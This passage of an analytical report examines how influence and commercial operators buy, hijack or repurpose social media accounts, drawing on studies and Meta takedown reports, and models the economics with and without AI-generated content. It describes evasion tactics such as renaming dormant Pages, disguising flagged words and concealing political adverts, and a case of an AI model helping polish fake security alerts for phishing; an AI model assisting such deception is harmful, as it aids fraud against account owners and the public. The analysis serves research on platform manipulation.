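The study measured the strength of the link with odds ratios, which compare the odds of something in two groups. The odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. From the percentages above, the odds of finding AI content on a repurposed Fameswap channel were about 5.6 times the odds for a comparison channel. For the Social Blade channels, the ratio was 3.1.

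Repurposed channels also differ from other channels in many ways unrelated to AI. A logistic regression therefore estimated how each feature relates to repurposing while holding the other measured features constant, including the age of the oldest video, upload frequency and subjects covered. The odds ratio for AI content fell to about 3.2 on Fameswap and 1.9 in the Social Blade sample. The margins of error are wide, at roughly 2.1 to 4.8 and 1.3 to 2.8, but both ranges stay above 1, the value that would mean no link.

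An odds ratio of 1.9 can still mean that few channels with AI content change identity. If 0.25% of channels without AI content did so in three months, about 0.47% of otherwise similar channels with AI content would.

Among the subjects and types of content that Cuevas and colleagues labelled, AI-generated content was the strongest predictor of repurposing in the Social Blade sample. In the Fameswap sample, the odds ratios for cryptocurrency (about 5.8) and gambling (about 4.4) were higher, though the paper calls AI-generated content the strongest predictor.

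The figures show an association, and there are several reasons not to read them as proof that AI leads people to repurpose channels:

- **The order of events is unclear.** The researchers suggest that buyers use AI because it lets them produce videos cheaply once they have a channel. But the "entertaining facts" channel with 1.19 million subscribers was using AI tools before it turned to politics. In that case AI may have helped to build the audience that someone later used.
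- **The labels depend on disclosure.** GPT-4o could recognise AI content only if the uploader had mentioned it or the titles and descriptions gave it away. If people who repurpose channels disclose AI use more often than others, the odds ratio is too high. If they hide it more often, the ratio is too low.
- **The Fameswap figure mixes two differences.** The researchers compared repurposed Fameswap channels with ordinary Social Blade channels, not with Fameswap channels that had kept their identity. Part of the 3.2 may reflect how channels for sale differ from other channels, whether or not anyone repurposes them.

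The Social Blade figure does not have the last problem because both groups come from the same source, so 1.9 is the better measure of the link between AI content and repurposing.

### Repurposed accounts on Twitter

Elmas and colleagues studied how people used Twitter accounts before and after a change of identity. Their data was the Internet Archive's 1% sample of public tweets from September 2011 to June 2020. Each tweet included the account's profile at the time, so they could compare old and new names. They hand-labelled accounts drawn from those Twitter had linked to state-backed campaigns and from popular accounts with at least 5,000 followers. Most of their comparisons were between 1,595 repurposings and 1,385 ordinary name changes.

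People who repurposed an account were much more likely to delete tweets. The account's tweet count fell in 32% of repurposings, compared with 5% of other name changes. The real share of accounts with deletions is probably higher, because an account that deleted 50 tweets and then posted 60 would show no fall.

Among the popular accounts, repurposed accounts averaged about 327,000 followers before the switch, compared with 139,000 for accounts that changed name for other reasons. The researchers caution that active accounts, which tend to have more followers, were more likely to appear in their sample. They found #TeamFollowBack, a hashtag people use to trade follows, on 36 repurposed accounts and seven others.

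In the state-linked set, accounts were often inactive for long periods before someone repurposed them. The researchers suggest that owners who had lost interest sold them, or that hijackers took accounts whose owners were unlikely to notice. The researchers did not see this pattern among popular accounts.

An operator could choose an audience before repurposing an account. One Saudi account promised to follow back anyone who followed it and posted only Islamic quotations, which Elmas and colleagues suggest may have been a way to attract religious followers. After it reached about 90,000 followers, its operator deleted the old tweets, renamed it @QtrGov and used it to spread a false rumour of a coup in Qatar, with a fake video of gunshots. The rumour drew 2,300 interactions, fewer than three for every 100 followers, and other accounts helped to promote it.

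A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples flagged 106,548 popular Twitter accounts as possibly repurposed. The classifier makes mistakes, so some of these accounts had changed for innocent reasons. By May 2022, about two years after the data ended, Twitter had suspended 20.7% of the flagged accounts and another 7.3% had been deleted. Most remained, perhaps because Twitter's rules did not explicitly ban repurposing.

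### Why followers stay

Subscribers may not notice the change or may never see the new posts. Some may not be real people, and new viewers may replace those who leave. All of these could be true of one channel. Cuevas and colleagues take the steady growth as a sign that most users remain unaware of the switch. However, they did not ask any subscribers, and growth would look the same if people had noticed and not bothered to leave.

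People rarely unfollow accounts even when they have good reason to. In *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders*, Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak (2024) compared the accounts that about 2,500 active Twitter users followed in March and October 2023. The users dropped 3.3% of their ties to accounts that had shared false health claims, or about 0.52% a month, and 4.33% of their ties to other accounts. The researchers note that people in an earlier laboratory study had said they would unfollow accounts that spread misinformation more often than these users did.

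These Twitter accounts had not changed identity, and many of their followers probably liked what they posted, so the study gives a baseline rate of unfollowing and does not show how people react to a switch. Still, that rate is very low. At 0.52% a month, a channel with 100,000 subscribers would lose about 1,500 in the 12 weeks that Cuevas and colleagues measured. If a change of identity made people five times as likely to leave, the channel would lose about 7,000, which a moderate number of new subscribers could hide.

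Followers whom the account followed back were even less likely to leave. In a larger sample of about 900,000 followers, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that people dropped 0.89% of mutual ties to the accounts sharing false claims, compared with 2.14% of one-way ties. This may help explain why follow-back schemes suit people who plan to repurpose an account. The followers these schemes attract have little interest in the account's posts, but they may also be unlikely to unfollow it.

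The Turkish account Oy ve Hilesi still had 34,000 of its 40,000 followers about seven years after its sale. Its loss was not unusual. In a sample of 9.3 million Twitter users, 26% had fewer followers after two years than at the start, according to *Why Did They #Unfollow Me?* (2018).

Some followers of a renamed Page may stay because they never see its new posts. In the first quarter of 2026, posts from public accounts that people followed made up only 14.7% of views in the US Facebook feed, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*. Frequent posting can drive followers away, however. *The Bursty Dynamics of the Twitter Information Network* (2014) found that a sudden increase in tweets led users to lose followers, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found that people were more likely to unfollow accounts that tweeted often. An operator who revives a dormant account with dozens of posts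 a day might therefore lose more followers than one who starts slowly.

When people do notice, they can react quickly. Followers of the Paraguayan vaccine account complained as soon as it became a party account. Subscribers could also warn one another in the comments under a video, but repurposed Fameswap channels averaged 55 comments per video, while the comparison channels averaged 88. Cuevas and colleagues think some operators may limit comments to avoid scrutiny, although it could also be that fewer people cared enough to write.

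Fake subscribers would not notice a change of owner or leave because of it. It is hard to tell how many there are, but the repurposed Fameswap channels had a suspiciously high rate of likes, averaging one for every 28 views, compared with one for every 127 on the comparison channels. Sellers or buyers may have paid for likes, but a few very popular videos, or a style of video that attracts likes easily, could also explain the difference. The repurposed channels in the Social Blade sample did not show the same pattern.

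The best-supported explanation is that new viewers replace or outnumber the old ones. *How repurposed YouTube channels spread misinformation and undermine platform integrity* (Silverman, 2025) describes a channel that had made embroidery videos for Brazilians and abruptly began posting in English about the trial of the music producer Sean "Diddy" Combs. Another, Pak Gov Update, went from short videos about Pakistani government benefits to half-hour AI-narrated videos about the same trial. Silverman could not tell whether anyone had sold the channels. Either way, few Brazilians who subscribed for embroidery videos are likely to have wanted trial coverage in English, so the operator must have been counting on YouTube to find other viewers.

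On Facebook, posts from sources that users had no connection to accounted for 39.0% of US feed views in early 2026, up from 24% in the third quarter of 2023. Before the 2020 US election, Pages run from Eastern Europe that spread disinformation reached 140 million Americans a month, according to an internal Facebook report described in *Facebook's algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election* (Menczer, 2021). Of the people who saw their posts, 75% followed none of the Pages.

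Outside researchers can rarely measure who sees a post, but Meta gave some of them access to its figures for the 2020 election. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 networks that had misled people about who ran them. One, a group in Kosovo, used a compromised comedy Page and six fake accounts to post memes and links to articles copied from Fox News. Its posts reached about 10.5 million American Facebook users. About 3.6 million saw a post directly from the group's accounts, and about 7.7 million saw one reshared by somebody outside the group. Some people saw both.

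The figures do not show how many of the 3.6 million had followed the comedy Page before the group took it over. Followers may have mattered most at the start, by giving the posts their first reactions and shares. Across the 49 networks, only 5.67% of the Facebook users who saw a post reshared one, but those reshares accounted for most of the largest networks' reach.

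## What takedown reports show about influence operations

Influence operations are organised and usually concealed efforts to shape opinion for a political end. For most of them, outsiders have nothing like the data Meta shared on the 2020 US election, so they have to rely on takedown reports, in which a platform describes a network it has removed. Meta has published these reports since 2017, and they often explain how the operators got their Pages, groups and followers.

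### How Meta compiles a report

An investigation may begin with Meta's own detection systems, a news story or a tip from another company. Investigators look for accounts that share internet infrastructure or behave alike, and try to trace them to real people. If they conclude that a network has broken the rule on CIB, Meta removes it for its behaviour, regardless of what it posts.

Each entry in Meta's takedown reports normally lists the accounts, Pages and groups removed, along with the network's origin, targets, follower count and advertising spending. The follower count is the number of accounts that followed at least one of the network's Pages, so an account that followed five of them counts once. Entries do not usually include the number of people who saw the posts. Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of security policy, explains in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia,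 Vietnam and the US* that the advertising figure covers all spending by the removed accounts, both real and fake.

The definition of CIB has changed. Facebook (2018) objected to networks of accounts that misled people about who they were or what they were doing. The think tank ISD, in *Hoodwinked* (2020), found the policy "still somewhat cloaked in mystery". In August 2023 Meta described CIB as an effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at its centre. Meta's August 2026 definition is broader, since it requires neither a strategic goal nor an effort to manipulate public debate. Counts from different years are therefore not strictly comparable.

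Meta's takedown reports have become less frequent. Its index (Meta, 2024) consists mostly of posts about individual takedowns up to 2019, monthly summaries from early 2020, and quarterly reports from 2022. In December 2025 Meta moved to two reports a year.

### Audiences built on harmless content

In August 2018 Facebook removed 52 Pages and 19 accounts connected to Myanmar's military. Together they had almost 12 million followers, but that total overstates the audience of the covert ones because it includes followers of openly military accounts, such as that of the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. Forty-six of the Pages posed as independent sources of news and opinion.

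In October, Facebook removed 13 more Pages, which had about 1.35 million followers and names such as "Beauty and Classic" and "Young Female Teachers". According to Fortune (2018), The New York Times had found that the military controlled Pages presented as fan pages for pop stars and national heroes. In December, Facebook removed another 425 Pages with 2.5 million followers in total, including one called "Let's Laugh Casually". Facebook did not explain how the military had gained these followers. People who followed a Page for jokes or beauty tips had no obvious reason to wonder who ran it.

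On 20 December 2019, Facebook banned The BL, the pro-Trump outlet that ran groups through fake American profiles. A week earlier, Snopes (2019) had publicly asked why it was still on the platform. The BL's Pages had about 55 million followers, and it had spent up to $9.5 million on adverts. Some of its fake accounts also joined groups to post its articles. Gleicher attributed the network to Epoch Media Group, a US media company, and people in Vietnam working for it. The publisher of the company's newspaper, The Epoch Times, had disputed a connection.

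Although The BL posted mainly about American politics, the vast majority of its followers lived outside the United States. A week before the ban, Snopes had estimated its audience at over 28 million and its advertising spending at at least half a million dollars, but reporters could not see the network's full size.

A more recent network, run from France and Spain, avoided Facebook's requirement that advertisers declare political adverts. Its operators paid for patriotic adverts with no political content to gather followers in France and seven African countries, then put political messages in ordinary posts to those followers. In August 2026 Meta reported that the network's Pages had about 184,200 followers and that it had spent around $21,400 on adverts. The posts promoted hostility to Ukraine in France and military cooperation with Moscow in the Sahel. Meta found links to freelancers who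 were probably working for Russians. Some of the fake profiles that ran the Pages seem to have come from account farms, businesses that create or age accounts in bulk for others to use.

If the operators spent all of that money on gaining followers, they paid about $116 per 1,000, more than ten times the asking price of the Facebook Page on ForoBeta. They probably paid less, since some followers will have found the Pages without an advert. But unlike someone who buys a Page, they could choose the countries their followers came from.

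Before Hungary's 2026 election, a Russian network used Pages that it had kept in reserve. The operators had created some of them months earlier and posted genuine news there to make them look authentic. Just before the campaign began, they renamed the dormant Pages all at once. They then ran undeclared political adverts to promote AI-generated material from fake news websites, much of it aimed at Tisza, a party opposed to Fidesz. The network had only four Pages, with about 15,200 followers. Meta does not report how many followers they had before the renaming, so it is unclear whether the operators wanted the followers or only the Pages' age.

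### Pages and groups acquired from others

In 2023, Meta linked Spamouflage, a sprawling pro-China operation, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Meta removed 7,704 accounts and 954 Pages, which had about 560,000 followers. It concluded that the operators had probably acquired the Pages from spammers, along with fake followers who were mostly from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil. The operation targeted people in Taiwan, the United States, Australia, Britain and Japan, as well as Chinese speakers elsewhere.

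The operators often made no effort to disguise the change in a Page's content. Some Pages had previously carried adverts for phone cases, lingerie or children's accessories, and one switched abruptly from lingerie adverts in Chinese to English posts about riots in Kazakhstan. Meta found no evidence of substantial engagement from real communities, and many of the comments came from other Spamouflage accounts. The operators may not have cared about engagement, since Meta suggests they may simply have been trying to meet a production quota.

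A Turkish network in the same report seems to have bought groups more successfully. It ran about a dozen websites that posed as independent news media and probably earned money from adverts. It promoted them through 107 Facebook groups with around a million members in total, an average of more than 9,000 each, and 49 Pages with 1.9 million followers. Some of the groups had changed their names significantly and appeared to have come from other owners. The posts mixed sport and entertainment with support for the governing party, the AKP. Meta linked the network to several individuals, including some associated with Turkuaz Gazetesi, an online news outlet.

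Most of the group members could read the posts, because the network operated in Turkish and targeted people in Türkiye. However, Meta does not report how many of the groups the operators had acquired from others, whether they had paid for them, or how many of the million members were real.

### Compromised accounts

Meta seldom describes political operators hijacking a popular Page. It more often finds compromised personal accounts among a network's administrators. One Russian network in the August 2026 report used both fake and compromised accounts to run 24 Pages and a group. The Pages had about 64,600 followers and posed as local organisations and opinion pollsters in countries including Moldova, Libya and the Central African Republic. The network spent around $27,600 on adverts. Some of the people behind it had previously been suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian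 influence organisation that closed in 2023.

A compromised account may look less suspicious as an administrator than a new profile would, but it does not necessarily come with an audience. Meta does not report that the network stole any of the 24 Pages. The Turkish network also used compromised accounts to manage its Pages and groups and to post and like its own material.

### Hiring people and renting space

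Operators can also hire someone who already has a genuine account and knows the target country. In December 2025 Meta described a network of freelance social media managers in eight African countries, including Mali, Nigeria and South Africa. They were probably working for people in Russia, and Meta believes that most did not know it. Some advertised on freelancing websites such as Upwork.

The freelancers created Pages that looked like local news outlets and ran undeclared political adverts against France and the United States. They disguised words that might attract Facebook's attention, writing "fr@nce" and "4ng0la". They often ran almost identical adverts within two days of each other, which Meta took as a sign that they were receiving instructions outside its platforms. The Pages had about 621,400 followers, and the network had spent around $107,300 on adverts.

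Hiring freelancers makes the client harder to find, because a freelancer in Senegal who posts from a real local account does not look like part of a foreign operation. Meta saw clients quickly replace the freelancers it removed. Some freelancers also returned with fake accounts to rebuild similar Pages. Meta cites this, along with their attempts to hide political adverts, as its reason for treating the network as coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB).

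To a lesser extent, the operation paid established media outlets that invited advertisers to message them. This is closer to renting an audience than capturing one, since the outlets keep their Pages and sell access to their followers. Meta does not say whether the 621,400 figure includes those followers.

Operators also use news websites this way. One Russian network placed opinion articles on legitimate African sites, falsely crediting some to real people. Meta noted in March 2026 that this was consistent with outside reports of Russians paying for space.

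Some networks post in groups run by other people. A Polish operator created both left-wing and right-wing profiles and posted in civic groups that matched each profile's politics. According to Meta, the operator aimed to influence people across the political spectrum and bought no adverts. An Iranian network that targeted African countries, including Nigeria and South Africa, posted in local activist groups. These operators could have reached many more people than followed their own Pages, but Meta's figures do not include that audience.

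### Doppelganger, an operation without followers

Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that began in 2022, shows that an operator may not want an audience of its own. It first became known for copying the websites of European newspapers and spreading links to the copies through simple fake accounts. By August 2023, Meta thought the campaign had given up on building an audience. It gave its Pages names like "Frizzy Impeccable" and kept replacing them as Meta took them down.

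By late 2024 the campaign was trying to place large numbers of adverts consisting of a picture and a short text, with no link. Meta says its systems typically block these before anyone sees them. The adverts stopped for more than a month in early 2026, then returned in March with Hungary as a new target. Meta removed that activity before the election.

The Doppelganger influence operation has survived years of removals, but its survival does not show that it works. Meta attributes it to Russian contractors, including the Social Design Agency. In 2023 Meta pointed out that such contractors benefit from continuing an ineffective campaign as long as the client pays, and have reason to exaggerate its results.

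The people behind Doppelganger have also started smaller campaigns that do try to attract followers. One promoted the Strong Armenia party before Armenia's June 2026 election, using a media brand called "Ar Media" and AI-generated characters aimed at Armenians abroad. Its Pages had about 9,600 followers. Another combined opinion surveys containing leading questions with political adverts in countries including Moldova and the United States. Its Pages had about 8,000 followers.

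### Comparing the cases

The figures below come from Facebook and Meta. "None described" means that the company did not mention AI in its account of the network.

| Network and date of report | How it sought an audience | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Page followers | Advertising | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar military, December 2018 | Entertainment and lifestyle Pages | 135, 425, 17 | 2.5 million | No figure | None described |
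| The BL, 2019 | Adverts and fake accounts in groups | 610, 89, 156 | 55 million | Under $9.5 million | Profile photos |
| Spamouflage, 2023 | Pages acquired from spammers | 7,704, 954, 15 | 560,000 | At least $3,500 | None described |
| Turkish news sites, 2023 | Some groups acquired from others | 34, 49, 107 | 1.9 million | $21,000 | None described |
| African freelancers, 2025 | Hired local managers | 67, 70, 2 | 621,400 | $107,300 | None described |
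| France and Spain, 2026 | Patriotic adverts, then politics | 8, 24, 0 | 184,200 | $21,400 | Some, not specified |
| Russia to Hungary, 2026 | Dormant Pages, renamed together | 6, 4, 0 | 15,200 | $1,400 | Website content |
| Russia to Moldova, Libya and others, 2026 | Pages run through fake and compromised accounts | 16, 24, 1 | 64,600 | $27,600 | Some, not specified |

The number of accounts removed is a poor measure of audience size. Meta removed almost a thousand times as many accounts from Spamouflage as from the network in France and Spain, but Spamouflage's Pages had only about three times as many followers, and most of those followers were probably fake.

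The August 2026 report gives counts for 12 networks. Adding the totals together gives about 352,000 Page followers, just over half of them for the network in France and Spain. Three other networks had most of the Instagram followers: a commercial operation in Israel that probably worked for several clients (about 248,000) and two Iranian networks (about 79,400 and 77,200).

### What the operators used AI for

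Meta found generative AI in every coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) network it described in August 2026. A single AI-generated profile photo would be enough for a network to count, but some operators used AI much more extensively. One Russian network invented a think tank called the International Burke Institute, said to be based in Israel, with an index that supposedly measured how independent countries really were. The operators used AI to generate the faces of its analysts and journalists, along with videos of the same invented people talking to the camera. They also placed research papers by fictitious authors on academic websites. The network spent about $6,400 on adverts, but its Pages had only around 200 followers, and its Instagram accounts also had around 200.

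The Israeli operation used an AI company's model to write relevant comments, which clusters of fake accounts posted under the operation's main accounts. The operators called this system "Mother-Child". The comments made the main accounts look popular, which may have led the platform to recommend them to more people. Meta does not report how many of the 248,000 followers came from these comments, or how many were genuine.

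A network that Meta attributed to the Pakistani military's public relations wing used AI at almost every stage. The operators used it to identify people to target, write in English and Urdu, generate comments praising the government, and create video interviews with realistic but invented journalists. The network's Pages had about 64,000 followers, after it spent roughly $3,000 on adverts.

AI clearly helps small teams produce more material and more believable characters. But two networks in the August report both used it, and one had 200 followers while the other had 184,200. The difference more likely comes from how the operators looked for followers and how long they had been at work. The France and Spain network first offered people something they might want to follow, whereas the fake institute offered an index of sovereignty, which probably appealed to fewer people.

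### What the reports leave out

CIB reports exclude many deceptive networks by design. Gleicher (2020) explained in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* that Facebook routinely acts against inauthentic behaviour that does not amount to CIB. In December 2025 Meta mentioned commercial networks, mostly in Asia, that used AI to produce sensational news and draw people to websites full of adverts, but it did not say how many Pages or followers they had. The 756 Dutch-language Pages run from Vietnam had 8.7 million followers in total, about 25 times as many as the Pages of all 12 networks in the August 2026 report combined. Many of these followers were fake, but this still suggests that commercial operators may control much larger audiences than the political networks that appear in takedown reports.

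Meta says it aims to report comprehensively on the CIB networks it disrupts, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. The August report describes one campaign linked to the Social Design Agency as an example of several that Meta removed, so its list of CIB networks was not complete.

In December 2025 Meta revised its policy so that genuine Pages and groups that an influence operation had targeted, managed or co-opted could stay online if the communities themselves were not involved. This is fairer to members, who would otherwise lose their group because of an intruder's actions. But counts of removed Pages and groups may now omit genuine communities that operators had taken over, so a drop in reported captures would not necessarily mean that operators were capturing fewer groups.

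Meta's figures include only the networks it found, often with outside help. The New York Times helped with the Myanmar case, and public reporting prompted the Spamouflage investigation. Meta also credited help from VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, in the case of the African freelancers, from an unnamed company in the Pakistan case, and from OpenAI in the case of the fake institute. Meta treats its findings as evidence that its detection methods work, a claim that a later section examines.

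Influence operation takedowns also involve far fewer accounts than ordinary enforcement. The six networks of coordinated inauthentic behavior that Meta described from the fourth quarter of 2025 had 641 Facebook accounts in total, while the company acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts in the same quarter. Most of those fake accounts probably had nothing to do with politics, but Meta could not have examined each one closely enough to be sure.

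Each company also sees only part of an operation. Meta found Spamouflage on more than 50 platforms and forums, including YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, but Meta's follower figures for the operation cover only Facebook and Instagram. After Meta removed several networks in late 2023, Stanford researchers looked for their activity on X, TikTok and Telegram (Stanford FSI, *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*). Microsoft and OpenAI both reported on an Iranian operation that targeted the 2024 US election, while Meta says the same operators had abandoned its platforms in their recent campaigns.

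An AI company can see that someone is asking its model for comments in the voice of a Moldovan voter, but it may not know which account will post them, or whether the operator built, bought or stole that account. A social media company can see an account's age, past names and administrators, but often has to guess how the operator produced the posts. The two kinds of company therefore sometimes exchange leads. OpenAI's information led Meta to the Burke Institute, and Meta gave OpenAI details of a Russian network in Africa, which OpenAI then investigated and removed. Operators make investigations harder by using several companies' models, so that each company sees only some of their requests.

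Follower counts can be misleading. Meta said it caught an Iranian network before the network had built an "authentic audience", yet about 41,000 accounts followed its Instagram profiles. Meta removed only 294 Instagram accounts, so the network's own profiles could not have made up most of those followers, and Meta does not explain who the rest were. It judged the operation a failure because hardly any real people had engaged with its posts.

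Follower counts do not measure persuasion. To measure it, researchers would need to compare people who saw a network's posts with similar people who did not, and takedown reports contain no such comparison. Meta gives vetted researchers an archive of removed networks' public posts, which they can use to study what the operators said and how their tactics changed, but the posts alone can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

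## Whether AI generation changes the costs and profits

Cheap images and text do not attract an audience by themselves. The fake Burke Institute, for example, had only about 200 Page followers. AI may still change how much an audience is worth to an operator, and therefore how much is worth spending to buy, steal or grow one.

### A simple model of the profit

Suppose an operator buys an account, posts to it every day and earns something from the people who see the posts. Over a fixed period, such as 200 days, the expected profit is:

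expected profit = E × n × (r − c) − A

- A is the price of the audience, meaning whatever the operator spends to get control of the account. A buyer pays the seller, a hijacker pays for phishing emails and malware, and someone who grows a Page pays for the posts and adverts that attract its first followers.
- n is the number of posts a day.
- c is the content cost of one post, including anybody's wages.
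- r is the revenue from reach: the number of times people see a post, multiplied by the average income from each view.
- E is the expected number of days that the account stays online during the period.

The operator pays A, the price of the audience, at the start and does not get it back if the platform removes the account a week later. Revenue and content costs both stop on removal, so they depend on how long the account survives, but A does not.

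About 85% of the channels listed on Fameswap were still online after 200 days. If the risk was the same every day, about 0.08% of the remaining channels were lost each day, and the expected number of working days (E) over that period was about 185. The buyer of a typical Fameswap channel would therefore lose less than 8% of its working days to removals.

Accounts that attract more attention from owners or platforms would do much worse. At a loss rate of 1% a day, E falls to about 87 days. If hijackers lost half of their stolen channels each day (an invented rate), E would be only two days. Someone who expects to lose an account that fast needs posts that earn a lot immediately, which helps explain why hijackers like cryptocurrency livestreams.

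### Content cost before and after AI

An operator who buys an account for $731, the average disclosed sale price on Fameswap, and posts ten times a day for 200 days makes 2,000 posts, assuming for simplicity that the account survives throughout. At $5 a post, perhaps for a freelancer's work, the posts cost $10,000 and the account is about 7% of the total. At 5 cents a post, they cost $100 and the account is about 88%.

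Both of those post costs are assumptions, but a staffing figure from BeeUp, the Hanoi company behind many of the Dutch-language Pages, provides a rough check. Its chief executive, Ngo Dang Hung, told reporters that about 25 employees made its posts.

At least half of the 756 Dutch-language Pages belonged to BeeUp, so suppose it also made half of their 931,000 posts over two years. Phương Linh's headline attributes 1,700 Pages to the company, about 4.5 times the 378 in Dutch. If its other Pages posted as often, BeeUp made roughly a million posts a year, or about 42,000 per employee, which is one every three minutes of the working day.

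At an assumed wage of $500 a month, labour would cost about 14 cents a post, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. The estimate assumes that the staff stayed the same size and that all the Pages were equally busy, and it leaves out software and management.

| Cost of one post | Cost of 2,000 posts | Total with a $731 account | Account's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 (assumed) | $10,000 | $10,731 | 7% |
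| 14 cents (estimated from BeeUp) | $280 | $1,011 | 72% |
| 5 cents (assumed) | $100 | $831 | 88% |

At about 37 cents a post, the operator spends as much on the account as on all its posts. If posts cost less than that, the account is the larger expense.

Ten posts a day is a Facebook routine, but the repurposed Fameswap channels that Cuevas and colleagues studied on YouTube uploaded an average of 5.65 videos a week, or about 160 in 200 days. At $5 each, the videos would cost about $800, so the account would already be nearly half of the total cost. However, $5 is probably too little for a video made without AI. In VnExpress' *Users grow frustrated as AI-generated 'trash' floods social media*, Le Duy Tan, a computing lecturer in Ho Chi Minh City, says that a few typed prompts can now replace filming, editing and sometimes hired professionals.

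Some operators still hire people. BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster in western New York, interviewed a journalist from the Canadian broadcaster CBC about YouTube channels with tens of millions of views and supposedly Canadian presenters. One presenter told CBC that people from the Netherlands had hired him, and gave CBC his contacts and scripts. Three others were American. One of them, a former professional golfer from Indiana who now works as a voice actor, said he had not known he was part of a misinformation campaign. These operators evidently thought a human face or voice was worth paying for, so a successful channel's content is not always nearly free to produce.

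### What operators earn from a post

Platforms pay some creators directly. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, describes people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines who learned to make AI images for Facebook from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram. One influencer, Gyan Abhishek, told viewers in Hindi that Facebook's "performance bonus" paid $100 per 1,000 likes. He said a picture of an emaciated man covered in insects, which had received 700 likes within a few hours, must have earned $100, though at the rate he gave it would have earned $70.

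If the rate was right, each like was worth 10 cents, so two likes would have covered BeeUp's estimated cost of 14 cents per post. But the rate was one man's claim, and people who teach a way to make money online have reason to exaggerate the earnings. It also dates from August 2024, so it is a poor guide to what Facebook pays now. Abhishek also said that American viewers brought in more money per view, which is probably still true. Brazilian buyers of TikTok accounts pay extra for American ones for the same reason.

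The incomes account sellers advertise are much lower. Among the 164 marketplace listings with a stated income, the median was $136 a month. At that rate, an account would earn about $827 over an expected 185 days. After paying $731 for the account and 5 cents each for ten posts a day, the buyer would be left with about $3. At 14 cents a post the buyer would lose about $160, and at $5 a post more than $9,000. Sellers may exaggerate, and accounts with an income probably sell for more than the average account. Still, cheap content seems to turn a clear loss into roughly breaking even, and an operator would then need an above-average account to make a substantial profit.

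Other operators, such as the Vietnamese firm HTV, use the platform only to find readers and earn their money from adverts elsewhere. *Vietnamese firm targets Canadians with fake AI news for profit* (Downes, 2026) summarises a CBC investigation which found that HTV mass-produced AI articles and linked to them from its Facebook Pages, some with millions of followers. The articles carried adverts for fungus medication, the Bank of Montreal and tourism in Nova Scotia. The advertisers had probably never heard of the sites. Lavigne and colleagues found that Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges had placed adverts from Canadian companies and public bodies on the websites in the network they studied.

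A post's income is the number of people who see it, multiplied by the share who click the link and by what advertisers pay per visit. If a post has 10,000 views, one viewer in 100 clicks, and advertisers pay $10 per 1,000 visits, the post earns $1. All three numbers are assumptions, and a link that readers have to look for in the comments may get fewer clicks. At the assumed wage, BeeUp's 25 employees cost $12,500 a month, or about $7 for each of its 1,700 Pages. At $10 per 1,000 visits, a Page would need only a little over 700 visits a month to cover its share of the wages.

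BeeUp's Pages did not need loyal readers, because the company made money even if a reader clicked only once, for example on a false report of a celebrity's death. Lead Stories notes that much of the Pages' output was fairly benign, such as invented family dramas and soap opera gossip.

Scams can earn far more per view than advertising. In the livestreams that Liu and colleagues measured, four in every 100,000 views produced a victim, who paid nearly $4,800 on average. That is about $190 per 1,000 views, compared with 10 cents in the advertising example. At that rate, a scammer could recover the price of a $731 channel after fewer than 4,000 views.

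This average overstates what a typical scam earns, because a few very large payments made up half the money. Many of the viewers were probably already looking for cryptocurrency, and subscribers to a cooking channel would be less likely to pay. Even at a hundredth of the measured rate, though, the scam would earn more per view than the adverts. This may be why cryptocurrency was so much more common on repurposed Fameswap channels than on ordinary ones. Police and regulators quoted in the AI Incident Database put Canadian losses to investment fraud at $310 million in 2024, although that figure covers fraud by every method, including phone calls.

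### Two predictions about the value of an audience

The account costs $731 in every row of the table above. Once content is cheap, the account makes up most of the total cost, but only because spending on content has fallen. Its larger share therefore doesn't show that audiences have become more valuable.

A better test is how much more an operator can earn with a bought account than with a new one, which costs almost nothing to open. To recover its price over an expected 185 days, a $731 account has to bring in about 40 cents more per post than a new account would. The cost of content doesn't affect this comparison, because the operator has to make the same posts either way. AI can therefore change the value of an audience only indirectly, by changing how many operators want one, how much they post, or how well a new account does without one.

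One prediction is that cheaper content will make audiences the scarce input. Few people could profitably run a Page about cabins or celebrities if each post cost $5, but many could at 5 cents, and each could also afford to post more often. They would then compete for a limited number of established accounts, which would raise prices and make theft more attractive. Cuevas and colleagues lean toward this view, arguing that dedicated marketplaces and cheaper content have together expanded the trade in accounts. They expect the market for real audiences to keep growing if nobody intervenes.

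The opposite prediction is that AI makes audiences easier to replace. An operator can generate hundreds of pictures, post them on dozens of new Pages and keep the ones that do well. When the platform recommends posts to strangers, a new Page can reach many people before it has followers. The gap in earnings between a bought account and a new one then shrinks, and the price of bought accounts should fall towards the cost of growing one from nothing.

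AI may also make stealing an audience cheaper. Meta reports that one person used its AI model to polish fake Meta security alerts, a kind of message that hijackers send to Page owners. The person asked it to remove emojis so that the messages looked more professional and to add device and location details to make them more believable. Social engineering appeared in fewer than 5% of the prompts that Meta's system flagged for possible hacking, but people who want help writing a convincing email can use many other models.

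### Listings and prices

The eightfold growth in Fameswap listings since 2021 is consistent with both higher demand, which would lead more owners to sell their accounts, and AI making accounts cheaper to grow, which would lead more people to grow them for sale.

The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the later count included old listings that sellers had never deleted. Beluri and colleagues found about a third as many listings in the first half of 2024, and the market is unlikely to have nearly tripled by March 2025. Some of the growth may have come before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

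Account prices could show which prediction is right, because scarcity should raise them and easy replacement should lower them. However, the two marketplace studies each covered only a few months, so neither shows how prices for comparable accounts have changed. In some categories, asking prices on Fameswap were well above the price of artificial followers. This suggests that a real audience still commands a premium, but it doesn't show whether that premium is growing.

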